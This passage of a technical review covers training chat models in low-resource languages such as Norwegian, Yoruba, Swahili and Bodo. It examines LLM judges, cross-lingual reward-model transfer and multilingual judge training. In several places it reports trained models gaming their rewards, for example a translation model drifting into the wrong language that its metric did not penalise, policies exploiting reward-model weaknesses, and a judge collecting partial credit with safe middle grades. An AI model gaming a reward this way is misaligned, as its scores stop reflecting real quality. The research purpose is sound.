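If the judge's scores are unrelated to fluency, the correlation is zero and average fluency stays the same. If the policy's answers are all about equally fluent, the standard deviation is close to zero, so even a judge that prefers clumsy wording can reduce fluency only slowly. NorMistral's answers were mostly fluent, and the judge wasn't asked to assess fluency, so the correlation and the standard deviation were probably both small.

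For the same reason, this kind of training can't teach a model to be fluent unless the judge rewards fluency. Samuel and colleagues likewise conclude that their method preserves fluency but doesn't create it. The policy's score did rise from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 steps and then stayed there, but the rise came from answering in Norwegian instead of English. The judge's instructions capped English answers at 2 points out of 10.

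Research on forgetting gives a further reason to expect on-policy training to preserve fluency. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on mathematics, science and tool use. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the models' other abilities less. The further a model's answers on the new task moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence, the more it forgot. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The paper also proves, for a simplified case in which answers are either right or wrong, that reinforcement learning ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that always answer correctly. SFT can end much further away, because it pulls the model towards text that it might never have written.

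The KL penalty is probably not the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without the penalty and mostly found a similar balance between learning and forgetting. The models forgot less because they learned from their own answers. SFT also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

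Both of these studies used tasks with answers that a program can check. With a fallible judge, on-policy training can still fail badly. The translation model that Liu and colleagues trained with MetricX also learned from its own outputs, but it went from occasionally using the wrong language to doing so regularly, because MetricX didn't penalise it. The Norwegian experiment differed in that its judge penalised the wrong language and had no comparable flaw that the policy could exploit.

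### Is judging easier than writing?

Samuel and colleagues argue that the method works because it is easier to evaluate an answer than to write one. A judge doesn't need to write good Norwegian to notice that an answer leaves out half the question. Their results support this, since Qwen 2.5 14B had the lowest fluency of the eight judges but answered 89.6% of the reading questions correctly. Razin and colleagues also showed, in an experiment with routes through a network, that a model can recognise a correct answer without being able to produce one.

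This argument is much weaker when the quality to be judged is fluency. Someone who would write "på en natt i mai" may not notice anything wrong with it in another person's text. The judges that Arabov and Khaybullina tested in Bashkir agreed moderately with native speakers on grammar but hardly at all on language correctness. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to the more natural Swedish version in only about 40% of pairs, less often than chance. The test didn't measure the model's verdicts as a judge, but a model with such preferences could easily reward translationese.

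The Norwegian judges may therefore have done little harm partly because they weren't instructed to reward fluency. Their instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length. Style included whether the text was easy to read, but not whether it sounded native. The researchers didn't test a judge that also scored fluency. By the simplified model above, scoring fluency could improve the policy if the judge can recognise good Norwegian and harm it if the judge prefers translationese.

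### Would it work with a weaker judge?

Samuel and colleagues say that a judge needs to understand the language well enough to evaluate answers. Their experiment doesn't show how well that is, because all eight judges scored between 86% and 92% on the reading questions. The experiment included no judge like the open reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested in Bodo and Santali, which often did no better than guessing.

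For each prompt, the judges also received the human-written English answer from No Robots, with instructions to analyse it before scoring the Norwegian answer. This lets a judge use its English to make up for gaps in its Norwegian. A developer could do the same in Yoruba if the prompts come from an English dataset, but questions written by Yoruba speakers, for example about local clinics or customs, don't come with English answers. Seeing an English answer might also lead a judge to favour answers that follow its wording, though the eight policies stayed fluent.

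The experiment also gives little evidence on whether a weak judge makes the answers worse in other ways. Samuel and colleagues write that the choice of judge seems to affect other qualities of the answers, and they call Mistral Nemo a poor reward model compared with larger ones. But they report only fluency for the eight trained policies. A policy trained with a weak judge could give a parent wrong advice about a child's fever in fluent Yoruba, which may be more dangerous than the same advice in clumsy Yoruba because it sounds more trustworthy.

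### Would it work in a language with less text?

The method needs a model that already writes well, and Norwegian has far more text for pretraining than most languages. To train NorMistral-11B, described in *Small Languages, Big Models* (2024), Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues had about 24 billion words of Bokmål, 500 million of Nynorsk (the other written form of Norwegian) and 40 million of Northern Sámi, an indigenous language of Norway, Sweden and Finland. They repeated text in the smaller languages up to 16 times and added English, computer code and related languages such as Danish and Swedish. On a summarisation test with the same texts in both forms of Norwegian, the model scored 45.0 in Bokmål and 32.6 in Nynorsk. If a lack of text limits fluency in Nynorsk, fluency would presumably be much harder to achieve in Northern Sámi, which has less than a tenth as many words as Nynorsk.

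Fluency may also need more text than grammar does. Kunz tracked the Swedish models during pretraining and found that the Llama model preferred correct grammar almost from the start, but took longest to learn to prefer natural Swedish to translationese. A much smaller model trained only on Swedish, with about 25 billion tokens, reached 58% on this test, and one that had learned English first reached 69%. Pretraining in English helps, but a few million words of text in a language might teach a model correct grammar without natural wording.

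In the extreme case, models can barely write the language at all. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) asked models to write in Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia, and found that about 84% of the words weren't Hitu. A judge choosing among eight such answers has no fluent one to pick. Adding a human-compiled vocabulary to the prompt cut the share of non-Hitu words to about 6%, so outside knowledge of the language can help where training on the model's own answers can't.

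The evidence is more encouraging for languages between Norwegian and Hitu. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained translation models for languages including Dyula, Wolof and Central Aymara. The reward depended only on how well a translation could be turned back into the original English. The translations nevertheless became more fluent in most of the languages, though not in Bhojpuri. The paper measured fluency by the probability that a language model trained only on the target language assigned to the text. This is a rough substitute for the judgment of native speakers, because bland or repetitive text can also score well.

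*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports gains in Tibetan after only a small amount of SFT. The reward was an output's similarity in meaning to a reference, with no LLM judge. Overlap with reference headlines rose from 0.22 to 0.25. These results show that a policy can improve from its own outputs in a language with much less text than Norwegian, but they don't show that its Tibetan sounds natural.

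### How far the analogy with weak-to-strong generalisation goes

Samuel and colleagues compare their result with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the idea. This can happen because the strong model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the imperfect labels are enough to get it to use that knowledge. NorMistral likewise had knowledge of Norwegian that its judge lacked.

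In weak-to-strong generalisation, however, the labels are for the same task on which the strong model improves. The Norwegian judge didn't score fluency, so the policy didn't have to overcome the judge's errors about it. The policy kept an ability that the training mostly didn't affect. A closer analogy would be a policy that gives more accurate or helpful answers than its judge could recognise, because the judge does reward those qualities and the policy can learn the judge's mistakes about them.

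*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical reason for caution. It derives limits on the strong model's errors. For good results, the weak model has to do well on new examples and be calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy. The strong model also shouldn't train too long, or it will start to learn the weak model's mistakes. Calibration could be a problem in low-resource languages, since the models Grimbly tested in African languages were badly calibrated.

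In many low-resource languages, the judge is the stronger model. If a developer trains a small open model in Yoruba with a large commercial judge, the judge is probably better at Yoruba than the policy. It can then recognise good answers that the policy rarely writes, so the policy's own Yoruba limits improvement more than the judge's does.

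## Can preferences learned in English be carried over?

Preferences learned in English carry over fairly well to other languages that a model can already use. Reward models trained only on English comparisons have improved models in Spanish, Turkish and Korean, sometimes more than reward models trained in those languages did. The evidence for low-resource languages is thinner and mixed. LLM judges preferred the trained models in Irish, Maltese and Welsh, but ordinary training on translated English preferences made models worse in Swahili and Bengali.

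### Why English preferences might transfer

If a multilingual reward model represents "take the child to a clinic" in much the same way in English and Yoruba, training that raises the score of the English sentence should also raise the score of the Yoruba one. A developer could then use English preferences, which are plentiful, to train a reward model that scores Yoruba answers. Or they could do all the preference training in English and check whether the policy's Yoruba answers improve too.

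*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) supports this explanation. DPO training against toxic text in English also made models less toxic in other languages. How well a model matched sentences with their translations predicted the effect. A developer could run this matching test in Yoruba with only a set of translated sentences. However, the experiments covered only high- and mid-resource languages, because the program that measured toxicity didn't support others.

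### Reusing a reward model in another language

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained separate reward models on human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries in every language. PaLM-2-L, an LLM judge, compared the picks with ordinary summaries from the same policy, so 50% means no improvement:

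| Language of the summaries | English reward model | Reward model in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| Spanish | 66.1% | 62.4% |
| Russian | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Turkish | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Vietnamese | 63.1% | 58.0% |

The English reward model did better than one trained in the target language in all five languages. With reinforcement learning it did better in four of them, by smaller margins. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns quirks specific to its training language, such as favoring certain words, and that a policy writing in the same language can exploit these more easily. A simpler explanation is that there was more English data, with 14,031 rated summaries compared with fewer than 9,000 in each other language.

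Human raters checked only the English and Spanish results. In Spanish, they preferred the English reward model's picks 67% of the time and the Spanish reward model's picks 69% of the time, so transfer worked but did no better than using a Spanish reward model. In a chat task, they preferred the English reward model's Spanish picks only 52% of the time, compared with 65% when PaLM-2-L was the judge. Each human figure comes from about 100 comparisons, but this 13-point gap is too large for chance alone to explain.

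Transfer also worked less well without SFT examples in the target language. With translated English examples instead, the summaries picked by the English reward model lost to the original SFT model's summaries in all five languages. Reinforcement learning made up for this in four of them. None of the six languages is low-resource, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could differ in languages with less data.

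### English preferences against translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared English preference data with translations of the same data. They took 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained two small models on each version. They tested the results on translations of RewardBench. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the English-trained reward models were than those trained in the test language, averaged over the two models:

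| Category | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.3 | −12.6 |
| Chat-Hard | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 2.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 21.8 |

The average advantage is about 4 points, but most of it comes from the mathematics and programming questions under reasoning. Without them, it shrinks to about 1.5 points. Machine translation can easily damage a program or a formula, so the results may mainly show the harm from training on translated data. Hong and colleagues didn't collect preferences from native speakers, so the results don't show that English preferences are better than theirs. In Chinese chat, one of the English-trained reward models scored only 55%, close to guessing.

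The researchers also examined how training changed the models' representations of the same text in five languages. Training in English changed these representations least, and training in Korean made them most alike across the languages. This complicates the case for transfer, because representations must be similar enough across languages for a preference to carry over, but training that makes them nearly identical seems to lose other useful information.

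Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to label a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers for DPO. Training on the English reward models' labels raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by an average of 9.5 points across the four languages. The win rate was never more than 1.5 points below that of the version trained with the target language's reward model. An LLM judged these comparisons.

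### Training in one language and testing in another

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training itself transfers across languages in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They used Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, all in Joshi and colleagues' classes 3 to 5. For each prompt, one model wrote an answer directly in the target language, and another wrote an answer in English, which the researchers machine-translated. A reward model preferred the direct answer 91% of the time, so training on these pairs also taught Aya to avoid translationese.

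The researchers trained on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or spread over five languages. They compared DPO with RLOO, an on-policy method. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models with the original in the languages left out of training. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement:

| Training languages | Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
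| English | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

English-only training helped a little, and spreading the same number of prompts over five languages helped much more, at least with RLOO. But training with RLOO on 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages made the model much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, since more languages and prompts give the policy more chances to find the reward model's weaknesses.

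### Weaker transfer to Swahili, Telugu and Bengali

Some of the clearest evidence that transfer weakens in lower-resource languages comes from training on puzzles whose answers a program can check, which removes the need for a fallible judge. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models this way in *GRPO Beyond English*. On French puzzles, training in English produced 85% of the improvement that training in French did. The figure was 61% for Telugu and 54% for Swahili, where English training added 17.3 points and Swahili training added 32.2. The models mostly reasoned in English whatever the language of the puzzle, so the ability to write good Swahili prose might transfer even less well than puzzle-solving.

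Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, found a sharper drop with preference data. They translated 3,000 English preference pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and trained three models on the English and translated pairs together. In the first three languages, ordinary DPO always beat the SFT model. In Swahili and Bengali it always lost. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, adjusted for answer length, for DPO and for CRPO, the researchers' alternative:

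| Model | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

CRPO ranks four answers to each Swahili prompt: the better one in Swahili, the better one in English, the worse one in Swahili and the worse one in English. The policy learns from every pair of these answers. The pairs that mix languages train it to answer in Swahili, and they link the Swahili answers to English ones that it can already tell apart by quality.

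CRPO helped in every case, but it clearly beat the SFT model only with Llama 3 8B, which also did best of the three models on a Swahili knowledge test. Llama 2 scored no better than chance on that test. These results fit the idea that transfer requires some command of the target language. All three models are old, so newer ones might do better. GPT-5 both translated the training data and evaluated the results, and no Swahili or Bengali speakers checked its judgments.

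### Contrasting a model's own answers

In CROCO, Zhang and colleagues use an English-trained reward model only to rank answers that the policy has written itself. It has four steps:

1. A translation model translates English prompts into the target language.
2. The policy writes 64 answers to each prompt.
3. The reward model, which is built on a multilingual model, scores them.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a preference pair. The rejected one is the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean. The policy then trains on these pairs with DPO.

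If the scores follow a bell curve, only one or two of the 64 answers fall below that cut-off. Earlier research on English found that such an answer works better than the worst one.

If a reward model gives all answers in a language the same bonus, the bonus cancels out when two answers in that language are compared. But Zhang and colleagues also trained on seven languages together, so a pair could combine a Danish answer with a French one. These mixed pairs did little harm, since average scores for the larger policy's answers differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, while the standard deviation within each language was about 6. Mixed pairs could do more harm if they include a language that the reward model strongly favours, as an older Skywork model favours Ukrainian.

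Two LLM judges compared the trained models with the originals in the seven languages, all well-resourced. Both preferred the trained version of EuroLLM-9B in every language, with win rates of 51–58%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, one judge preferred the trained version in all seven languages, but the other slightly preferred the original in English and Danish. The more favourable judge and the reward model's base were both Qwen models, which may have inflated that judge's preference for the trained versions.

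The researchers also trained EuroLLM-9B separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, and it beat the original in all four. This is the most direct evidence here that an English-trained reward model can help in a low-resource language, since Irish is in class 2. But LLMs again judged the answers, and no speakers of the four languages rated them.

Training EuroLLM on only English prompts and answers raised its scores on a set of language tests in six other languages by about 0.4 points on average, while training in each language raised them by about 0.9. Italian accounts for the whole difference, and without Italian, English training was slightly better.

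CROCO's results and those of Dang and colleagues both suggest that a policy should learn from its own answers, though they seem to disagree about DPO. Dang and colleagues found that on-policy training beats DPO. But when Zhang and colleagues scored fresh answers throughout training in Danish, the model barely improved, while DPO on a fixed set of pairs gained about 0.6 points. CROCO's fixed pairs came from the policy itself, whereas Dang and colleagues' came from other models. CROCO's gains also shrank when another model wrote the answers.

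### Mixing languages in one training group

A model may know a fact in one language and get it wrong in another. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, give the example of a Japanese question about which city is home to the fashion house Ferragamo. The model answered Rome in both Japanese and English, but Florence, which is correct, in French. Their method lets the policy learn from whichever language works best:

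1. A "router" chooses languages for each question, based on its topic and any region it concerns.
2. The policy writes some answers in the question's own language and the rest in the chosen ones.
3. A multilingual model measures how close each answer is in meaning to a reference answer. An answer in the wrong language gets a reward of zero.
4. The policy learns from the whole group with GRPO, and the router shifts towards languages that earned higher rewards.

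Comparing answers across languages is only fair if the scores mean the same thing in each. Guo and colleagues therefore measured how similar translations of the same text score for each pair of languages, and corrected for the differences:

reward = similarity − λ × (average for this language pair − average for all pairs)

The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. In one example with a Korean reference answer, a Korean answer scored 0.937 and a Chinese one 0.934. After correction they scored 0.905 and 0.926, so the Chinese answer ranked higher. This may not have been an improvement, because the Korean answer seems to cover more of the reference. The researchers compare two correction formulas but don't report a run without correction.

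The training set had 4,885 examples in 14 languages, with annotations from native speakers. None of the languages is low-resource, and Indonesian, in class 3, is among those with the least data. Most of the tests had known answers, and LLMs graded the answers to open-ended questions about culture. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 28.6 before training, 30.4 after ordinary GRPO and 32.2 after the new method. With Llama and Gemma models, the new method beat GRPO by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

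Even with Qwen, the router may account for little of the improvement. The researchers first used SFT to train the model to answer in a specified language, and without this step the new method did no better than GRPO. A fixed mix of 75% English answers and 25% in the question's language scored 31.9, almost as high as the router. In languages absent from training, the new method scored slightly lower than GRPO.

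### Rewarding closeness to an English answer

Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*, treat English as the standard, or "pivot". A large expert model answers a reasoning question in English, and the policy answers a translation of the question in, say, Hindi. COMET, a translation metric, scores how well the policy's final answer matches the expert's. Another model compares their reasoning, once directly and once after translating the Hindi into English:

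reward = (answer match + reasoning match) × format

The format term is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The system has to check whether a Hindi answer means the same as the English one, but not whether it is good.

The researchers trained on Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Chinese and Korean. They tested the models on four multilingual exams with known answers, so they didn't need an LLM judge. The new method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 51.2 to 59.6, compared with 53.0 for SFT on the expert's translated answers and 52.0 for reinforcement learning with a conventional multilingual reward model. It also improved scores in six languages not used in training, including Bengali and Swahili, a class 2 language.

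However, the reward has no term for the language of the answer, so a policy could probably score well by answering in English. Liu and colleagues' translation model learned to use the wrong language when its reward had a similar gap. Exam scores might not reveal such a switch. Faisal and colleagues also note that the policy can't become better than the expert, since improving on the expert's answer earns no extra reward.

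### Does transfer import English norms?

The main objection to transfer is that it brings English content and norms with it. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts came disproportionately from Western users. A Yoruba model trained this way might get better at answering the questions Americans ask, rather than those Yoruba speakers ask. The pivot method could also lower the reward for a correct answer, for example if the English expert wrongly gave Rome as Ferragamo's base and the policy answered Florence.

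Reward models also can't use English data to learn distinctions that English lacks. For example, Yoruba has a respectful form of "you" for elders, and no English preference pair shows when to use it. Questions about a Nigerian market or a local clinic may hardly appear in English data. Some reward models respond more to a culture's name than to whether the facts about it are right, and more English preferences wouldn't necessarily fix that.

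Most of the tests above would miss these problems. Dang and colleagues, for example, used test prompts chosen to avoid cultural and geographic references, so a model could do well on them and still give a Yoruba speaker unsuitable advice.

The argument for transfer is that much of what makes an answer good doesn't depend on culture. An arithmetic error is wrong in every language, and so is advice to take ten times the safe dose of a fever medicine. Wu and colleagues consider it a modest assumption that a good English answer is still good in Spanish, though they expect transfer to work less well on culture-specific tasks. In CROCO, the reward model only chooses between answers that the policy wrote in the target language, so it can pick a local answer if the policy produces one and the reward model scores it accurately.

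Training in other languages can sometimes help with local questions too. Guo and colleagues tested models on Hindi questions about local facts and other cultures, which native speakers had written or checked. The training data contained no Hindi. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 13% to 17% after training with either GRPO or the routing method. Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed at about 1%, probably because it had learned too few of the facts for any preference training to help.

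The reply is therefore convincing for mathematics, safety and general advice, but much less so for questions whose answers depend on local knowledge or manners. The lowest-resource languages may present a more basic problem, because a reward model that does no better than chance, as was often true of Ghosal and colleagues' models in Bodo and Santali, can't pass on any preferences.

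## How can better judges be built, or needed less?

Most of the remedies tested so far make judges at least a little more accurate. The largest gain in a language with very little data came from showing a reward model well-chosen labelled examples, which raised its average accuracy in four Indian languages from 53% to 65%. Native speakers checked whether an improved judge produced a better chat model for only one of the judges below. They found that it did, in ten fairly well-resourced language varieties, but the improvement was less than half of what an LLM judge had measured. Developers can avoid using judges on tasks where a program can check the answer, but this excludes most conversation and helps little if the model is very weak in the language.

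| Remedy | Main cost | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a judge on data in many languages | A stronger model to write the data | Exams and an LLM judge |
| Train a judge on native speakers' ratings | About 100 rated pairs per language variety | LLM judges, and native speakers in ten varieties |
| Show the judge labelled examples | Labelled answers in the language and related ones | Translated preference pairs |
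| Have the judge apply a checklist | Criteria for each kind of task | Open-ended tasks in 50 languages |
| Compare verdicts across languages | Several translations and verdicts per answer | Questions with known answers |
| Train on tasks that a program can check | Translated tasks with answers | Exams |
| Reward similarity to a reference answer | Reference answers | Exams, text overlap and an LLM judge |

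### Learning from a stronger judge

A cheap way to get example judgments in many languages is to have a stronger model write them. Anugraha and colleagues trained their mR3 judges this way, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages:

1. They collected over 3 million examples in 125 languages from public datasets of human preferences, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4.1 wrote a scoring rubric for any example without one.
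2. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, judged the examples in three ways: with instructions and reasoning in English, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the language of the example.
3. The researchers kept an example only if all three verdicts were correct. They also dropped it if a smaller model was right five times out of five. From the remaining 441,199 examples they selected 100,000, favouring the harder ones.
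4. They trained smaller models to imitate the large model's reasoning and verdicts, starting with the easiest examples. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation.

The third step removes wrong verdicts, but it also removes every example that the large model misjudged in the local language. These are probably most common in the languages where that model is weakest, so mR3's training data may include few difficult cases in those languages.

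On M-RewardBench, this training raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 3 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter model by less than a point, so it is most useful to a developer who needs a small, cheap judge. Models did best with English instructions and English reasoning, both before and after training. Their accuracy improved most when they reasoned in the local language, where they became more accurate than the untrained models had been in English.

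Twenty native speakers of 12 languages also rated the judges' explanations in those languages on a scale of 1 to 3. The 14-billion-parameter mR3 scored 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, while the untrained Qwen3 model scored 2.06 and 2.05. Some of these languages have very little data and were absent from mR3's training. The ratings are encouraging, but a sensible explanation can still lead to the wrong verdict.

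To see whether mR3 could train a better policy, Anugraha and colleagues used it to label preference pairs for DPO. They did the same with Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a larger reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate in 23 languages | Exam questions in 44 languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 39.1% | 65.0% |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| mR3, 14 billion parameters | 45.2% | 68.8% |

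The win rates are against answers from GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the judge. Its own answer always came first, the position that LLM judges tend to favour. This should lower all three win rates, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates themselves. mR3 helped, but Nemotron helped slightly more on open-ended prompts, even though mR3 is 10 points more accurate on MM-Eval. mR3 did better on the exams, where the results don't depend on a judge. No native speakers rated the trained policy's answers.

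### Learning from native speakers' ratings

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, collected human ratings in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of Spanish and English, and Hindi written in Latin letters. They wrote prompts that call for local knowledge or manners, such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers translated the prompts and adapted them to each place. Chat models then wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three native speakers graded both from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy.

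The result is 6,423 rated pairs. The annotators had passed screening tests and used detailed rubrics, and their agreement was high (an alpha of 0.84), unlike that of LuxIT's annotators, who had a vague rubric. Native speakers can evidently agree on how natural a text sounds if someone explains what each score means.

The ratings let the researchers compare ways of using a judge. The table shows how often the judge's grades gave the same outcome as the people's grades (first answer better, second answer better or a tie). Picking an outcome at random would match the people's a third of the time.

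| Judge | Grading answers separately | Grading them side by side | Side by side, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% | not trained |

Showing both answers side by side costs nothing and helped every judge by 10 points or more. Part of the gain may come from avoiding false ties, since two answers graded separately on a five-point scale will often get the same grade. Giving the judge three graded examples hardly improved its results on this measure when it graded answers separately. Rubrics added 2.5 points on average when it graded answers separately and about 1 point when it saw them side by side.

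For the last column, the researchers trained judges on the native speakers' grades. A judge earned 1 point for each grade it got exactly right, half a point for a grade that was one off, and 1 point for putting the two answers in the right order. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the half points but without the point for order, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, lower than before training. It had probably learned to collect half points by giving safe middle grades.

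Accuracy still varied from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bangladeshi Bengali, though with fewer than 40 test pairs per variety, these figures could be off by more than 10 points. All the judges were worst at assessing local factual accuracy, and training barely helped with this. A few grades can't supply missing local knowledge, such as which dishes people cook for a festival.

Whitehouse and colleagues then used their trained Qwen3-4B judge to reward a policy built on the same model. They left out local factual accuracy because the judge was too weak at it. Other LLM judges and native speakers compared the policy before and after training:

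| Who compared the answers | Language varieties | Trained policy won | Trained policy lost | Gain in average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 1.16 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 0.78 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 0.36 |

The native speakers saw a real improvement, but they preferred the original answer more than a third of the time, compared with about a tenth for the Llama judge. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges reward a caricature of native style. Without the native speakers, the researchers would have reported more than twice the true gain.

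The ten varieties, which include German, Hindi, Thai and Tagalog, were chosen because qualified annotators were available. The gap between judges and people could well be larger in languages with less data.

### When does training data in the language pay?

Native ratings are expensive, so Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested a cheaper source for Basque. They call the language low-resource because open models have seen little of it and handle it poorly. They machine-translated 100,000 English examples in which GPT models had written answers, scores and explanations, and trained judges with 8 billion parameters on them. They then measured how well the judges' scores correlated with the reference scores on RECON, a test made in much the same way as the training data. These are averages for Basque over several models:

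| Training data | Correlation with reference scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| English | 0.64 |
| Basque | 0.72 |
| English, Spanish and Basque | 0.77 |

Training on translated Basque data was clearly better than training on English data alone, and using all three languages was better still, though that set was three times as large. But the model's proficiency in Basque mattered at least as much. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, reached 0.76 when trained on the English examples, while an ordinary Llama trained on the Basque translations reached 0.72. A developer who has to choose might do better to look for a model already proficient in the language than to translate training data for one that isn't.

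Translating the rubrics made the judges worse. When tested with English rubrics, judges trained with English rubrics reached 0.73, while those trained with translated rubrics reached 0.56. Together with mR3's results, this suggests keeping the instructions in English and translating only the text to be judged.

These gains disappeared for the larger model on FLASK, a test with a different origin, in which people had scored the English originals of the answers:

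| Judge of Basque answers | RECON | FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa 70B, untrained | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Latxa 70B, trained on all three languages | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2, untrained | 0.70 | 0.61 |

(Another of the researchers' tables gives 0.37 for the untrained model on FLASK, which would make the drop smaller.) A developer who tested only on RECON would choose the trained judge, although it agreed least with people. During training it increasingly gave the top mark and became worse at judging whether answers were factual or harmless. RECON's answers and scores come from GPT-4o, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from learning to imitate GPT-4o. Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that without training data of the right kind, a large untrained model is the better choice. Training did improve their smaller model on FLASK, but it remained worse than the large ones.

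### Choosing examples for a reward model

Retraining isn't the only way to use labelled data. Ghosal and colleagues left their two reward models unchanged and put labelled examples in front of the text to be scored. Their method, RELIC, is a way of choosing those examples. For Bodo it works like this:

1. It finds related languages with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali, by comparing numerical representations of their texts with those of Bodo texts.
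2. For each labelled Bodo answer, it looks up the 25 most similar good answers and the 25 most similar bad ones in a related language. These form 625 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer.
3. The reward model scores the Bodo answer once with each pair in front of it. If the Bodo answer is good, the most useful pair is the one that gives it the highest score. If it is bad, the most useful pair gives it the lowest.
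4. A small search model learns to rank the most useful pair first. It can then choose examples for new Bodo answers.

Averaged over both reward models, four languages and three datasets, accuracy was 52.7% without examples and 51.7% with random ones. RELIC reached 65.0%, compared with 56.7% for an earlier method that also trains a search model, but only to find relevant examples. On the safety pairs, choosing contrasting pairs and using related languages added about 6 points each when used alone, and 10 points when combined.

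This is a large gain for languages that the reward models handled poorly. If their mistakes were random, a developer would need about 7 times as many pairs as with a 90% accurate judge, down from about 220 times. But 65% accuracy is still low, and systematic mistakes would be as harmful as before.

RELIC also needs some labelled answers in Bodo. Someone has to read each answer and label it good or bad, but nobody has to find two answers to the same question. The search model learns from these labels, so it may have learned to tell good answers from bad and to pick examples that raise or lower the score to match. In that case RELIC is partly a new judge trained on Bodo data. Ghosal and colleagues tested it only on translated pairs and didn't train a policy with it, so it isn't known whether Bodo speakers would notice a difference.

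### Checklists and second opinions

A judge may also do better if its task is easier. To rate an answer's overall quality, it must weigh everything at once. For the question about a child's fever, it could instead use a checklist: whether the answer gives a safe dose, says when to see a doctor, and is in Yoruba throughout. Checking each item is closer to reading comprehension, which models often manage in languages they write badly.

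Sha and Zhu (2026) built rewards on this idea in *Verifying the Subjective*. Their checklists combine general reasoning steps with criteria for the task. A model writes a critique that follows the checklist and justifies each point, and the reward combines the quality of the reasoning with a check for consistent language. They train the policy with GRPO, adjusted to account for length and keep the variation in rewards stable. These adjustments address the earlier problems of Thai headlines that kept getting longer and reward models that barely distinguish between answers.

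They tested the method on seven kinds of open-ended task in 50 low-resource languages and reported substantial improvements, especially where ordinary reward models do badly. This is far wider coverage than any other remedy here. But a checklist can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. Adding "Does this sound natural?" won't help a judge that can't tell natural Yoruba from translationese.

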